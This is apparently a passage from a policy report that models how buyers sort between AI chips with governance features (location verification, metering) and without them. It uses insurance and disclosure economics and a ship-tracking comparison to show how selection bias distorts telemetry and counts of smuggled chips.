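The Center for AI Safety's estimate of smuggling in 2024 implies a value of $36,000 to $50,000 a chip. In the earlier examples, a feature raised the chance of losing a chip by 9 to 45 percentage points, so the added expected loss is about $3,200 to $22,500 a chip, before any fines or prison terms. For a dealer, the black-market markup sets a separate limit on what they would pay to avoid the feature.

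The cost of defeating a feature could be the lowest of the three limits. If a way to fake location checks cost $2 million to develop and almost nothing to repeat, it would cost $2,000 per chip for a smuggler with 1,000 chips but $200 per chip for one with 10,000. Large smugglers might then be less averse to a weak check than small ones. No reliable figures exist for this cost, so an analyst should ask security testers to estimate it before relying on the other numbers.

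A minimum is harder to find because it requires a case in which an evader bought an ungoverned chip while a governed version of the same chip was for sale at a lower price. The mining cards met that condition, but the market in smuggled AI chips doesn't yet.

### A range for each type of buyer

For lawful buyers, the best approach is to use surveys to estimate how much buyers dislike each feature relative to the others, and observed choices to estimate the overall size of their aversion. Suppose a survey puts aversion at $2,000 for location verification and $12,000 for metering, but rents imply that buyers will pay only $1,000 to avoid location verification. If the survey doubles the true figure for both features, the estimate for metering falls to $6,000. The exaggeration may well differ between features, so the analyst should try several ratios of stated to actual aversion.

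The ranges below are rough judgements for a $40,000 chip. They are based on the 15% sovereign-cloud premium, which comes from a real market, and the hypothetical examples in this and earlier sections.

| Buyer | Aversion to location verification | Aversion to the feature it dislikes most | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, insurer or university | $0 to $1,000 | Licensing: $200 to $6,000 | Staff time at the low end and the sovereign-cloud premium at the high end |
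| Neocloud outside the United States | −$15,500 to $3,150 | Licensing: below zero to $8,000 | Earlier export approval, set against lower rents and lost tenants |
| Foreign defence ministry | $0 to $10,000 | Licensing: $1,000 to $10,000, or far more in a likely conflict | Expected loss if someone disables its chips, and the value of keeping sites secret |
| Frontier developer that follows the rules | About $0 | Metering: below zero to $6,000 | Assurance about rivals, set against leaks, interruptions and later limits |
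| Reseller planning to divert chips to China | $0 to $50,000 | Licensing: $5,000 to $50,000 | Profit at stake, which rises and falls with the black-market price |
| Developer hiding a forbidden run | About $0 | Metering: $1,900 or more | Computing lost if a regulator stops the run, plus the value of the model |

The neocloud's range should narrow first, once Nvidia sets a start date and rents begin to change in response. The ministry's range may never narrow much, because it depends on how likely officials think a conflict with Washington is, and no price or survey can settle that. For the reseller, the most useful new evidence would be the share of flagged chips that BIS investigates.

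## Calculating who stays on governed chips and who leaves

An analyst who has estimated aversion and exit cost can work out which buyers will end up with governed chips and which won't. For each group of buyers, the analyst counts the chips for which aversion exceeds exit cost. The numbers in the example below are invented, because nobody knows how aversion varies within each group.

Suppose buyers want 1,000,000 chips in a year and the feature is location verification. Ordinary buyers want 900,000 of the chips, buyers who worry about confidentiality or foreign control want 90,000, and evaders who plan to divert chips to China want 10,000. The exit cost for most buyers is $9,000 a chip, as in earlier examples.

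Ordinary buyers would pay only $300 a chip to avoid the check, so nearly all of them stay. The 2% with short jobs leave because they can rent ungoverned chips for almost nothing extra. Among the confidentiality-minded buyers, 30% would pay more than $9,000 a chip to avoid the check, and they leave. Ninety percent of the evaders also leave, while the rest stay because they expect to fool the check and have little reason to avoid it.

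| Buyers | Chips wanted | Share that leaves | Governed chips | Ungoverned chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900,000 | 2% | 882,000 | 18,000 |
| Confidentiality-minded | 90,000 | 30% | 63,000 | 27,000 |
| Evaders | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5.4% | 946,000 | 54,000 |

Evaders hold 1% of all chips, about 0.1% of governed chips and 17% of ungoverned chips. Just a tenth of their chips therefore have the governance feature. But lawful buyers still hold five in six ungoverned chips, and those concerned about confidentiality hold half of all ungoverned chips.

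### If more lawful buyers leave

Suppose cheap ungoverned rentals become common, so that 20% of ordinary buyers and 40% of confidentiality-minded ones leave. The evaders do exactly what they did before. The ungoverned group grows to

180,000 + 36,000 + 9,000 = 225,000 chips

and evaders now hold only 4% of it. In the original example, evaders were about 20 times as likely to leave as lawful buyers (90% against 4.5%). Now they are only about four times as likely (90% against 22%), so knowing that a buyer left tells a regulator much less. Lawful departures give evaders cover, even though the number of evaders hasn't changed.

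A governance feature that annoys many lawful buyers does damage beyond lost sales. A regulator could reduce this damage by collecting less data or letting a trusted local auditor hold it, which would keep more buyers who care about confidentiality on governed chips.

### If avoiding governed chips costs more

If prosecutions and tighter rules on renting raise the exit cost from $9,000 to $20,000 a chip, 0.5% of ordinary buyers, 10% of confidentiality-minded buyers and 60% of evaders still leave. The ungoverned group shrinks to 19,500 chips, of which evaders hold 6,000, or 31%.

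The evaders' share of governed chips also rises, from 0.1% to 0.4%, because another 3,000 of their chips are now governed. Their shares of both governed and ungoverned chips can rise while the total number of evaders stays the same because lawful buyers come back in greater numbers than evaders do, leaving a small ungoverned group with a higher proportion of evaders.

If the check works, the rise in the evaders' share of governed chips helps the regulator, which can now catch evaders who were previously out of reach. Some evaders may instead give up. If the buyers of all 3,000 chips gave up, the evaders' share would stay at 0.1% and 3,000 fewer chips would go to China.

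Making it harder for buyers to leave governed chips usually means extending the rules to cover more products and activities. Ball describes how US export controls at first covered a narrow range of products but grew within about two years into a worldwide framework for data centres, chip exports and models, as the government tried to stop chips from reaching China by other routes.

### If every new chip has the feature

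A rule covering all new chips would remove the easiest way to avoid governed chips, but it wouldn't affect chips already in use. Suppose 3,000,000 older ungoverned chips are running and evaders hold 1% of them, or 30,000. Evaders who would have bought 9,000 new ungoverned chips instead buy 9,000 second-hand ones from lawful owners who are upgrading. Evaders then hold 39,000 older chips, or 1.3%, so owning an ungoverned chip is almost no evidence that its owner is an evader.

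Evaders' share of the older chips grows as lawful owners replace their hardware. If lawful owners eventually retire all but 156,000 of their older chips while evaders keep theirs, evaders will hold 20% of what remains. By then the chips will be too slow for frontier training, though not for small models.

| Scenario | Ordinary, confidentiality-minded and evader chips that leave | Ungoverned chips | Evaders' share of ungoverned chips | Evaders' share of governed chips |
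|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2%, 30%, 90% | 54,000 | 17% | 0.1% |
| More lawful buyers leave | 20%, 40%, 90% | 225,000 | 4% | 0.1% |
| Exit cost of $20,000 | 0.5%, 10%, 60% | 19,500 | 31% | 0.4% |
| Feature on all new chips | Leavers use older chips | 3,000,000 at first | 1.3% at first | 0.1% |

Buyers can also prepare for a rule before it takes effect. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips to hide some of their computing power, and might refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military data centres. The US government also can't impose the feature on chips that Huawei makes and sells in China.

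Under a universal rule, some buyers could still sort themselves within the governed group by type of check, because the Chip Security Act allows several. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls location signals the toughest. If Commerce let each buyer choose a check, evaders would tend to pick the one easiest to fool and would still count as governed.

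A small share of ungoverned chips can still be dangerous. Barnett points out that a large enough absolute number could support an unmonitored training run even if governments track most of the world's chips. The evaders' 9,000 ungoverned chips are under 1% of the market in the example. If one developer connected them all, and each did 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% of full speed, they would reach the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold in

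10²⁵ ÷ (9,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 2.8 million seconds, or 32 days

If 9,000 chips are spread among many small buyers, that is a limited failure to prevent smuggling, but the same number in one place could defeat the purpose of a rule against dangerous training.

### What buyers reveal by choosing

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models a market in which customers know their own risk of an accident and insurers don't. It shows that no single contract can serve both high-risk and low-risk customers for long, because a rival can always design one that attracts only low-risk customers.

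For example, suppose an accident costs $10,000, careful drivers have a 10% chance of one, and careless drivers have a 30% chance. With equal numbers of each, an insurer breaks even by selling everyone full cover for $2,000. A rival then offers to cover half the loss for $800. Careful drivers would expect to pay $1,300 with the rival, $800 for the policy and $500 in uncovered losses, so they switch unless they are very afraid of risk. Careless drivers would expect to pay $2,300, so they stay. The original insurer is left with the careless drivers, who each pay $2,000 but cost it an average of $3,000.

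If the market settles, careless drivers buy full cover for $3,000 and careful drivers buy limited cover at a low price. Each driver's choice reveals their risk, because careful drivers have less to lose by going without full cover.

A location check separated the German insurer from the Malaysian trading company in the same way, without either having to state its intentions.

Buyers sort this cleanly only if evaders alone have a strong aversion to governed chips, but an honest defence ministry may have one too. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) criticise the Rothschild–Stiglitz model because its customers differ in only one respect, while real customers have several kinds of private information. Chip buyers differ at least in whether they plan to break a rule and in how much they value secrecy, so a single choice of chip can't reveal both.

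Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that high-risk customers make low-risk ones worse off without gaining anything themselves. In the chip example, lawful buyers also bear most of the cost. The evaders who leave pay 9,000 × $9,000 = $81 million to avoid the check. The confidentiality-minded buyers who leave pay $243 million, and the ordinary buyers who stay accept a check they would have paid $265 million to avoid. Together, these two lawful groups bear more than six times the evaders' cost, even before counting the confidentiality-minded buyers who stay.

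The market may also fail to settle if high-risk customers are rare. In car insurance, careful drivers would then rather share a full-cover contract with a few careless ones than accept limited cover, but a rival insurer could still lure them away from the shared contract. Evaders are also rare among chip buyers, and the harm they do falls mostly on the public rather than on the chipmaker or its other customers, so a chipmaker would be tempted to win customers by dropping the governance feature for everyone. Competition alone is unlikely to keep governed chips on the market unless the feature brings buyers something they want, such as export approval.

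### Why avoiding the feature can look like bad news

A regulator could respond to evaders leaving governed chips by focusing its inspections on ungoverned ones. If BIS can check 5,000 chips a year and picks them at random from the whole market, it will find about 50 that belong to evaders. If it picks only from the ungoverned chips in the original example, it will find about 830, so the feature would help catch evaders who never bought a chip that had it.

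The theory behind this reply comes from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), which describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie about it, but may say nothing. A sensible customer will assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". The customer will likewise take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the true number.

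Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News*. In his "persuasion game", an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses what evidence to show a decision-maker, such as a customer or a regulator. The decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing evidence is very unfavourable, so the interested party discloses everything.

Suppose five neoclouds of equal size can't account for 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of their chips, and that accepting location verification would reveal a company's true figure. BIS inspects a company more heavily when it knows or suspects that more of the company's chips are missing. Each percentage point costs the company $1,000 a chip in inspections and delays.

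If nobody accepts the feature, BIS assumes that every company is missing the average of 2% of its chips. The company with no missing chips accepts the feature to avoid that assumption. The average among the other four is then 2.5%, so the company at 1% accepts as well. The average rises to 3%, the company at 2% accepts, and then so does the one at 3%. Only the company with the highest share of missing chips is left, and BIS can infer its figure without checking any chips.

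### When avoidance says little

The chain breaks if accepting the feature is costly. Suppose each neocloud loses $1,600 a chip by accepting, because some tenants object to the data collection. The company with no missing chips still accepts, since refusing would cost it $2,500. The company with 1% of its chips missing would pay $2,600 to accept ($1,000 for the missing chips plus the $1,600), so it refuses and pays $2,500. Four of the five companies now refuse, including this one, which has few missing chips.

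*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this and other reasons why sellers often stay silent in practice. Restaurants, for example, usually didn't display their hygiene reports until the law required it. A seller with good results may also fear having to keep disclosing if its results get worse. A neocloud could refuse location checks for the same reason, since dropping them later would look worse than never having accepted them.

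Some buyers have no governed chips for innocent reasons, such as having ordered before the feature existed or using a supplier that doesn't offer it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a seller whose quality tests sometimes produce no clear result. A seller who knows the product is bad can then stay silent and look like one who doesn't know. An evader with older chips can hide among lawful owners of older chips in much the same way, so a rule on new chips does little at first to expose evaders.

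The most serious problem is that a regulator may not know who avoided the feature. Milgrom's result holds only if the decision-maker can detect that someone is withholding evidence, which smugglers try hard to prevent. Suppose BIS knows about all 45,000 lawful ungoverned chips in the original example but only 900 of the evaders' 9,000. Evaders would then hold 2% of the ungoverned chips it knows about, and 5,000 inspections would find about 98 of their chips instead of 830. BIS would spend most of its time visiting defence ministries and privacy-minded banks, and might drive some of them to Chinese suppliers.

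An evader can use both governed and ungoverned chips. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko revisited the insurance model, this time letting customers hide some of their purchases. Everyone then buys the same visible contract, and high-risk customers secretly buy extra cover elsewhere. Similarly, a smuggler could run 1,000 governed chips as a respectable neocloud and keep 500 ungoverned ones in a warehouse under another company's name. Milgrom found that when a customer can take in only part of the evidence, the salesman shows the most favourable part. In the same way, a company that could choose which of its sites had location checks would choose the most compliant ones.

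Even a regulator that sees who refused may not draw the right conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one participant could disclose or withhold information and another had to guess what it was. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. BIS gets little feedback on companies it never inspects, so some random inspections would be worthwhile. They would find fewer evaders than targeted ones, but they would show whether refusal predicts diversion.

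Knowing that a buyer refused governed chips also doesn't help if the regulator can't act on it. BIS already assumes that a restricted institute in Shenzhen has no authorised chips, and it can't send inspectors there without China's consent. Treating avoidance as a warning sign is most useful against resellers and neoclouds in countries that cooperate, where the seller has to keep records of every customer and officials can count the chips.

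### The dispute over whether selection defeats the features

Ball argued in 2025 that on-chip governance could push AI use into "a kind of underground market". People can already run sophisticated models on consumer hardware and train modest ones across computers in different locations. He also expected such features to give rival countries another reason to build their own chip industries, after which the United States could no longer use chips as a tool of foreign policy.

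Ball was considering a mechanism inside the United States that would examine a chip's computations for signs of misuse. Such monitoring is far more intrusive than a daily location check and gives many more lawful users a reason to leave, as in the scenario where the ungoverned group grew to 225,000 chips. His argument is therefore much stronger against detailed workload metering than against location verification. He offers the move underground as a possibility and doesn't estimate how many users would make it.

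Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, agrees that restrictions can drive activity out of sight but concludes that governments should build more governance into hardware. He argues that restricting access alone moves demand to smugglers, offshore providers and other informal channels, but that more of the activity stays where auditors can see it if governments also offer an acceptable monitored option, such as subsidised computing in monitored data centres, though people determined to evade oversight still leave.

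As evidence of displacement, Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But those employees could open a banned chatbot in seconds for free, and a company that needs 1,000 AI chips can't avoid a rule so easily. His distinction between restricting access and offering a monitored alternative is more useful and fits the chip example. A subsidy for governed chips makes leaving more expensive for everyone and brings back the lawful buyers whose departure would otherwise hide the evaders.

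The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the most optimistic. In *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, it repeats its argument that verification would let BIS approve more exports, and adds that BIS could then focus its limited staff on smugglers.

How well this works depends on who the additional buyers are. Suppose verification persuades BIS to approve another 200,000 chips for Southeast Asia and stops half of all attempts at diversion. If 1% of the chips are for evaders, 1,000 reach China, and lawful buyers get 198,000 chips they couldn't have had before. If 10% are for evaders, 10,000 reach China, which is as many as all the evaders in the original example wanted. BIS restricts a region because it suspects a lot of smuggling there, so the share may be closer to 10% in some countries, but the Action Fund doesn't estimate it.

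Selection is likely to weaken location verification but not make it useless. Evaders have to pay to leave, some give up, and those who use authorised dealers may attract an inspection. Selection would weaken workload metering more, because metering repels more lawful buyers and because a few thousand chips outside the system may be enough for the training run it was supposed to detect.

### Risky users who have broken no rule

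The example has so far counted only evaders, but some lawful buyers also do dangerous work, such as training a model that could help build a biological weapon or speed up the development of more dangerous models. These buyers have no reason to avoid a location check.

Suppose 40,000 of the ordinary buyers' chips and 5,000 of the confidentiality-minded buyers' chips do work of this kind. If they leave at the same rates as the rest of their groups, 800 of the ordinary buyers' chips and 1,500 of the confidentiality-minded buyers' chips become ungoverned, and 42,700 stay governed. Such work accounts for 4.5% of governed chips and 4.3% of ungoverned ones. The check separates smugglers from other buyers very effectively but barely separates dangerous training from harmless work.

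Metering could have a different effect, because these developers may care more about keeping their methods secret and some can use chips of their own design. If they moved half the work on the 45,000 chips to ungoverned hardware and nobody else changed their behaviour, such work would use 2.4% of governed chips and 30% of ungoverned ones. All of it would still be legal, so an inspector who found it would have no grounds to stop it.

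A new law could make some of these developers evaders even if none of them moved a chip. If Congress banned the training and the owners of a tenth of the 45,000 chips continued it, 4,500 chips would be in illegal use. These evaders would probably be fewer and much better funded than the smugglers, and an exit cost of $20,000 a chip might not deter them.

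## What data from governed chips can and cannot say about risky use

Even if every governed chip sends telemetry, the regulator has no readings from ungoverned ones. To work out how common a risky use is across the whole market, it needs every term in this sum:

*total risk rate* = (governed share × risk rate on governed chips) + (ungoverned share × risk rate on ungoverned chips)

Telemetry measures the rate of risky use only on governed chips. In the invented market of 1,000,000 chips, where the risky use is diversion to China, 94.6% of chips are governed and evaders hold about 0.1% of those. If nobody diverts an ungoverned chip, the total rate is also about 0.1%. If buyers divert every ungoverned chip, it is about 5.5% (0.1% + 5.4%). The telemetry is consistent with any rate in that range, including the true rate of 1%.

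Selection bias is the error caused by observed cases differing systematically from the rest. Collecting more readings doesn't reduce it. An analyst who treated the 946,000 governed chips as a random sample would report a rate of 0.1% with a margin of error below 0.01 percentage points, but that rate would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

The gap between the lowest and highest possible totals equals the ungoverned share of the market. The true rate is 1% in each of these scenarios from the earlier calculation:

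| Scenario | Ungoverned share | Rate on governed chips | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.4% | 0.11% | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| More lawful buyers leave | 22.5% | 0.13% | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| Exit cost of $20,000 | 1.95% | 0.41% | 0.4% | 2.35% |

The regulator knows most about the market in the last scenario, although the telemetry looks worst there. A minister who judged the scheme by the rate on governed chips would prefer either of the other two scenarios. If the remaining 1,000 evader chips in the original example became ungoverned, the measured rate would fall to zero even though no smuggling had stopped.

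These ranges also assume that the readings are correct. If half of the evaders who stay on governed chips fool the check, the measured rate is only 0.05%.

### Buyers, jobs and behaviour

Selection distorts the data more for some risky uses than for others. In the earlier example, location checks barely changed the share of dangerous but lawful training on governed chips, so those chips were representative for this use. But location checks can't identify training. Metering could, but once developers had moved half of this training to ungoverned hardware, metering data would understate its share of all work by nearly half.

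A developer that owns both governed and ungoverned chips can choose which jobs to run on each. Suppose a law requires a licence for very large training runs, and a developer with 8,000 metered chips and 2,000 unmetered ones wants to do an unlicensed run on 1,000 chips. If it assigned chips at random, about 800 would be metered. It will instead use unmetered chips, so the meters will record none of the run. A regulator that counted participating companies would still include this one.

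Monitoring may also change what developers do. If a developer cancels a forbidden training run because its chips have meters, the meters correctly record no forbidden training, and the rule has worked. The regulator would be wrong only if it assumed that developers without meters had also cancelled their runs, or that this developer would behave the same way without meters.

### Separating safer drivers from safer driving

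Jin and Vasserman could separate selection from behaviour because the American insurer they studied had accident claim records for all its customers, whether or not they accepted a monitoring device. A chip regulator has no such records for buyers who avoid its checks.

To isolate the change in behaviour, they compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, then subtracted the change over the same period among drivers who had never completed monitoring. Monitored drivers made 0.009 fewer claims per six months while the device was in the car, a reduction of 23%. Monitoring lasted 142 days on average, and scaling the effect to a full six months gives the 30% figure from earlier. A later version of the paper's abstract gives the same figure.

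They then compared the two groups in their first six months, adjusting for differences the insurer already knew about, such as age and driving record. Monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer claims on average. Behaviour accounts for 0.009 of this difference and selection for the remaining 0.005.

Before those adjustments, unmonitored drivers averaged about 0.045 claims in the first six months and monitored ones about 0.032. Between 10% and 20% of new customers completed monitoring. If the share was 15%, the average for all customers was

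0.15 × 0.032 + 0.85 × 0.045 ≈ 0.043

An insurer that had data only from monitored drivers would therefore have underestimated claims by about a quarter. This error is far smaller than the tenfold one in the chip example, probably because most people who refused the device had nothing in particular to hide. Some bad drivers also volunteered. In the six months after monitoring, the worst-scoring fifth of monitored drivers made 40% more claims than unmonitored drivers, while the best-scoring fifth made 60% fewer.

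The study also warns against applying its results to drivers who refused monitoring. They may be less able to improve, so compulsory monitoring would probably reduce accidents by less than 30%. For the same reason, a trial of location checks among willing data centres could overstate the effect of a mandate.

### Fishing vessels that don't appear in tracking data

Many ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS). Rules on who must use it vary by country, vessel size and activity, and crews can switch it off. Fishing crews who want to avoid attention can therefore easily stay off AIS, much as buyers can avoid governed chips when they can get ungoverned ones cheaply.

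Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, trained neural networks to find vessels in satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021, then checked each vessel against 53 billion positions in public AIS tracking data. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the tracking data, compared with 21–30% of other vessels, mostly transport and energy ships.

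The missing vessels distort any comparison based on AIS alone. Fishing vessels were roughly 45% of all the vessels that the satellites detected. If we take the midpoints of the two ranges, they would be only about 22% of the vessels in the tracking data. In AIS data, Europe and Asia also appear to do similar amounts of industrial fishing, but 70% of the fishing vessels in the images were in Asia.

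The world's busiest fishing ground from 2017 to 2019 was off the west coast of the Korean Peninsula, and nobody had mapped it before. Activity there peaked each May, during China's moratorium on fishing in its own waters. The timing suggests that some boats responded by fishing where fewer people were looking.

An untracked vessel may be operating legally, either because it is exempt from carrying a transponder or because it is broadcasting where satellite reception is poor. Similarly, a chip that doesn't report may be exempt, in storage or behind a firewall. The radar survey was also incomplete, finding over 90% of vessels at least 50 metres long but a lower share of smaller ones.

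Incomplete tracking can still give an accurate map if the missing vessels behave like the rest. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* combined AIS and radar to study boats that fish with very long lines in parts of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. Radar was needed to show that boats with and without AIS signals had similar distributions. AIS alone would therefore have undercounted the fleet but shown roughly where it was.

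### Weighting and Heckman's model

Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the groups it under-represents. A governed chip that had a 50% chance of being governed would count twice, once for itself and once for a similar chip that sends no data. In the invented market, an evader's chip has a 10% chance of being governed, so each of the 1,000 governed ones would count as ten, giving an estimate of 10,000 evader chips, or 1% of the market.

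But a regulator that knew which chips belonged to evaders wouldn't need the estimate. If it knew only that 94.6% of all chips were governed, it would give every chip the same weight and still get 0.1%. It could do somewhat better by weighting chips by country, company type and order size. That method works if ungoverned chips in each category are as risky as governed ones, and if every category has some governed chips. The first condition is unlikely to hold for diversion, because evaders choose ungoverned chips for a reason that sales forms don't record.

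The economist James Heckman proposed a model in 1979 that allows for hidden reasons of this kind. Suppose a regulator wants to know what percentage of each neocloud's chips is missing, but gets that figure only from companies that accept location checks. The model has two equations:

*missing percentage* = *a* + *bx* + *u*

*company accepts if* *c* + *dz* + *v* > 0

Here *x* and *z* are things the regulator can see, such as a company's size and country, while *u* and *v* are hidden influences. If companies with more to hide are less likely to accept, *u* and *v* are negatively correlated. The analyst estimates each company's chance of accepting, then uses it to calculate how far the hidden influences among companies that accept probably differ from the average. The analyst adds this correction to the first equation as an extra variable. If the hidden influences follow a normal distribution,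 the variable is about 0.1 for a company with a 95% chance of accepting and 0.8 for one with a 50% chance, so the correction is much larger where many companies refuse.

The analyst also needs a variable in *z* that affects whether a company accepts but is unrelated to how many of its chips are missing. A randomly assigned discount would be ideal. If companies that accepted only for a large discount had more missing chips than those that accepted without one, companies that refused every offer would probably have even more. The estimate of how many more depends heavily on the assumed distribution, which is least likely to fit a few determined smugglers.

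### Worst-case bounds and random inspections

The range of 0.1% to 5.5% is a worst-case bound, calculated with a method developed by the economist Charles Manski. It requires correct readings and a reliable count of ungoverned chips, but no assumption about why buyers leave. Additional evidence can narrow the range. For example, if a regulator could establish that evaders held no more than 30% of the ungoverned chips, the highest possible total would fall from 5.5% to 1.7%.

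Random inspections would narrow the range much further. If inspectors picked 500 of the 54,000 ungoverned chips at random, they would expect about 83 to belong to evaders. Allowing for chance, this would put the evaders' share of ungoverned chips at roughly 13% to 20%, and the total for the whole market at 0.8% to 1.2%. Chips in one building usually have the same owner, so inspectors would learn far more from 500 chips at 500 sites than from 500 at one.

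To sample ungoverned chips at random, inspectors need a list of all of them. If BIS knew of every lawful ungoverned chip but only a tenth of those held by evaders, as in the earlier example, even a random sample from its list would give an estimate of about 0.2% for the whole market, not much better than the estimate from telemetry alone.

Following up suspicious readings with inspections, as CSET recommends, is a good way to catch smugglers, but it can't show how common smuggling is, because the readings come only from governed chips. CSET also suggests letting companies choose their own method of location verification at first, while regulators test the options. During that period, a difference in failure rates between two companies might reflect their methods rather than their honesty. Some random inspections of both companies would help determine the cause.

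### Counting chips from sales, customs and power

A regulator can estimate the number of ungoverned chips by subtracting governed chips from total sales. Nvidia publishes its revenue but doesn't regularly publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them by dividing the revenue from each type of chip by an estimated average price. Its model gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding versions made for China. Nvidia's own figures are 4 million and 3 million. The totals are close, but the Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low.

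When most chips are governed, a modest error in estimated total sales can cause a large error in the number of ungoverned chips. If an analyst overestimated the invented market by 15%, to 1,150,000 chips, subtracting the 946,000 governed chips would leave 204,000 ungoverned ones instead of 54,000. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90% range that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. A regulator should therefore ask chipmakers for their shipment records and match them to the chips that report.

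Customs records can show that chips are missing even if their owner has accepted no governance feature, as the import figures did for Megaspeed, but not where the chips went.

Power use offers another check on what a data centre's operator declares. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. A site with 5,000 declared H100s should therefore need about 7 megawatts at full load. If it draws 14 megawatts, it may have another 5,000 chips, or a lot of other equipment. Checking chips already smuggled into China this way would require power readings from China.

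Analysts can also combine two incomplete lists, as the longline researchers did with AIS and radar. Suppose customs records show 200 sites with AI chips, power data show 150, and 100 sites appear in both. Customs records then cover two-thirds of the sites in the power data. If they also cover two-thirds of all sites, there are 300 in total, including 50 on neither list. But a smuggler who falsifies customs forms probably also hides power use, so the real number on neither list would be higher.

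All these counts help a regulator estimate the ungoverned share in the formula. To estimate the risk rate on ungoverned chips, the regulator still needs inspections or other evidence of what the owners are doing.

### Fleet Intelligence before and after the requirement

The more than 100,000 GPUs on Fleet Intelligence were about 1.4% of the 7 million that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, but that total is more than a year old. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell GPUs in late 2024, so it sold nearly all of the first 3 million Blackwells within about a year. If its sales grew at the same rate as the market, it sold the equivalent of another 7.5 million over the following year. That would bring the total to about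 14.5 million GPUs, of which Fleet Intelligence would cover about 0.7%.

This projection is rough. Newer chips are faster, so the same computing power takes fewer of them, and Nvidia may not have grown as fast as its competitors. The total also includes delivered chips that are still waiting to be installed and some that owners have retired. But even at 10 million GPUs, the tool would cover only 1%. If it found no chip out of place, the worst-case range for diversion across all of Nvidia's chips would still run from zero to 99%.

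The chips on Fleet Intelligence are also a poor sample, because their owners volunteered. These owners probably keep better records than most, and smugglers had no reason to join. If evaders held 3% of Nvidia's chips, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 3,000 chips held by evaders, but this sample may contain none.

The requirement for neoclouds outside the United States will add companies that wouldn't have volunteered. The British neocloud Nscale will have to use the tool, but the large American cloud companies and CoreWeave, an American firm that is the largest neocloud according to Epoch AI, won't have to. Nvidia's top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia disclosures cited by Epoch AI. If foreign neoclouds owned 10% of the 14.5 million GPUs and all of them complied, coverage would rise from 0.7% to nearly 11%.

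The measured rate of diversion could then jump even if smuggling stayed the same. Suppose 0.1% of the 100,000 chips now on the tool are out of place, and the requirement adds 1.4 million chips, of which 1% are. The combined rate is

(100 + 14,000) ÷ 1,500,000 = 0.94%

Diversion would appear to have risen ninefold only because Nvidia had started checking a riskier group. To avoid this mistake, Nvidia should report voluntary and compulsory users separately and follow the same companies over time.

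Requiring neoclouds to install the tool doesn't remove selection altogether. A shell company that buys chips as a distributor or an ordinary business may not count as a neocloud, and a neocloud could install the tool on only some of its machines. Nvidia can detect partial installation by comparing the serial numbers of the chips it sold to each company with those of the chips that report. It would have to trace second-hand chips through other sellers.

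When it announced the requirement, Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products were still there. If it chose some of these sites at random from all its sales, including those to distributors and American companies, and published the results, outsiders could estimate how many chips go missing among customers who never use Fleet Intelligence.
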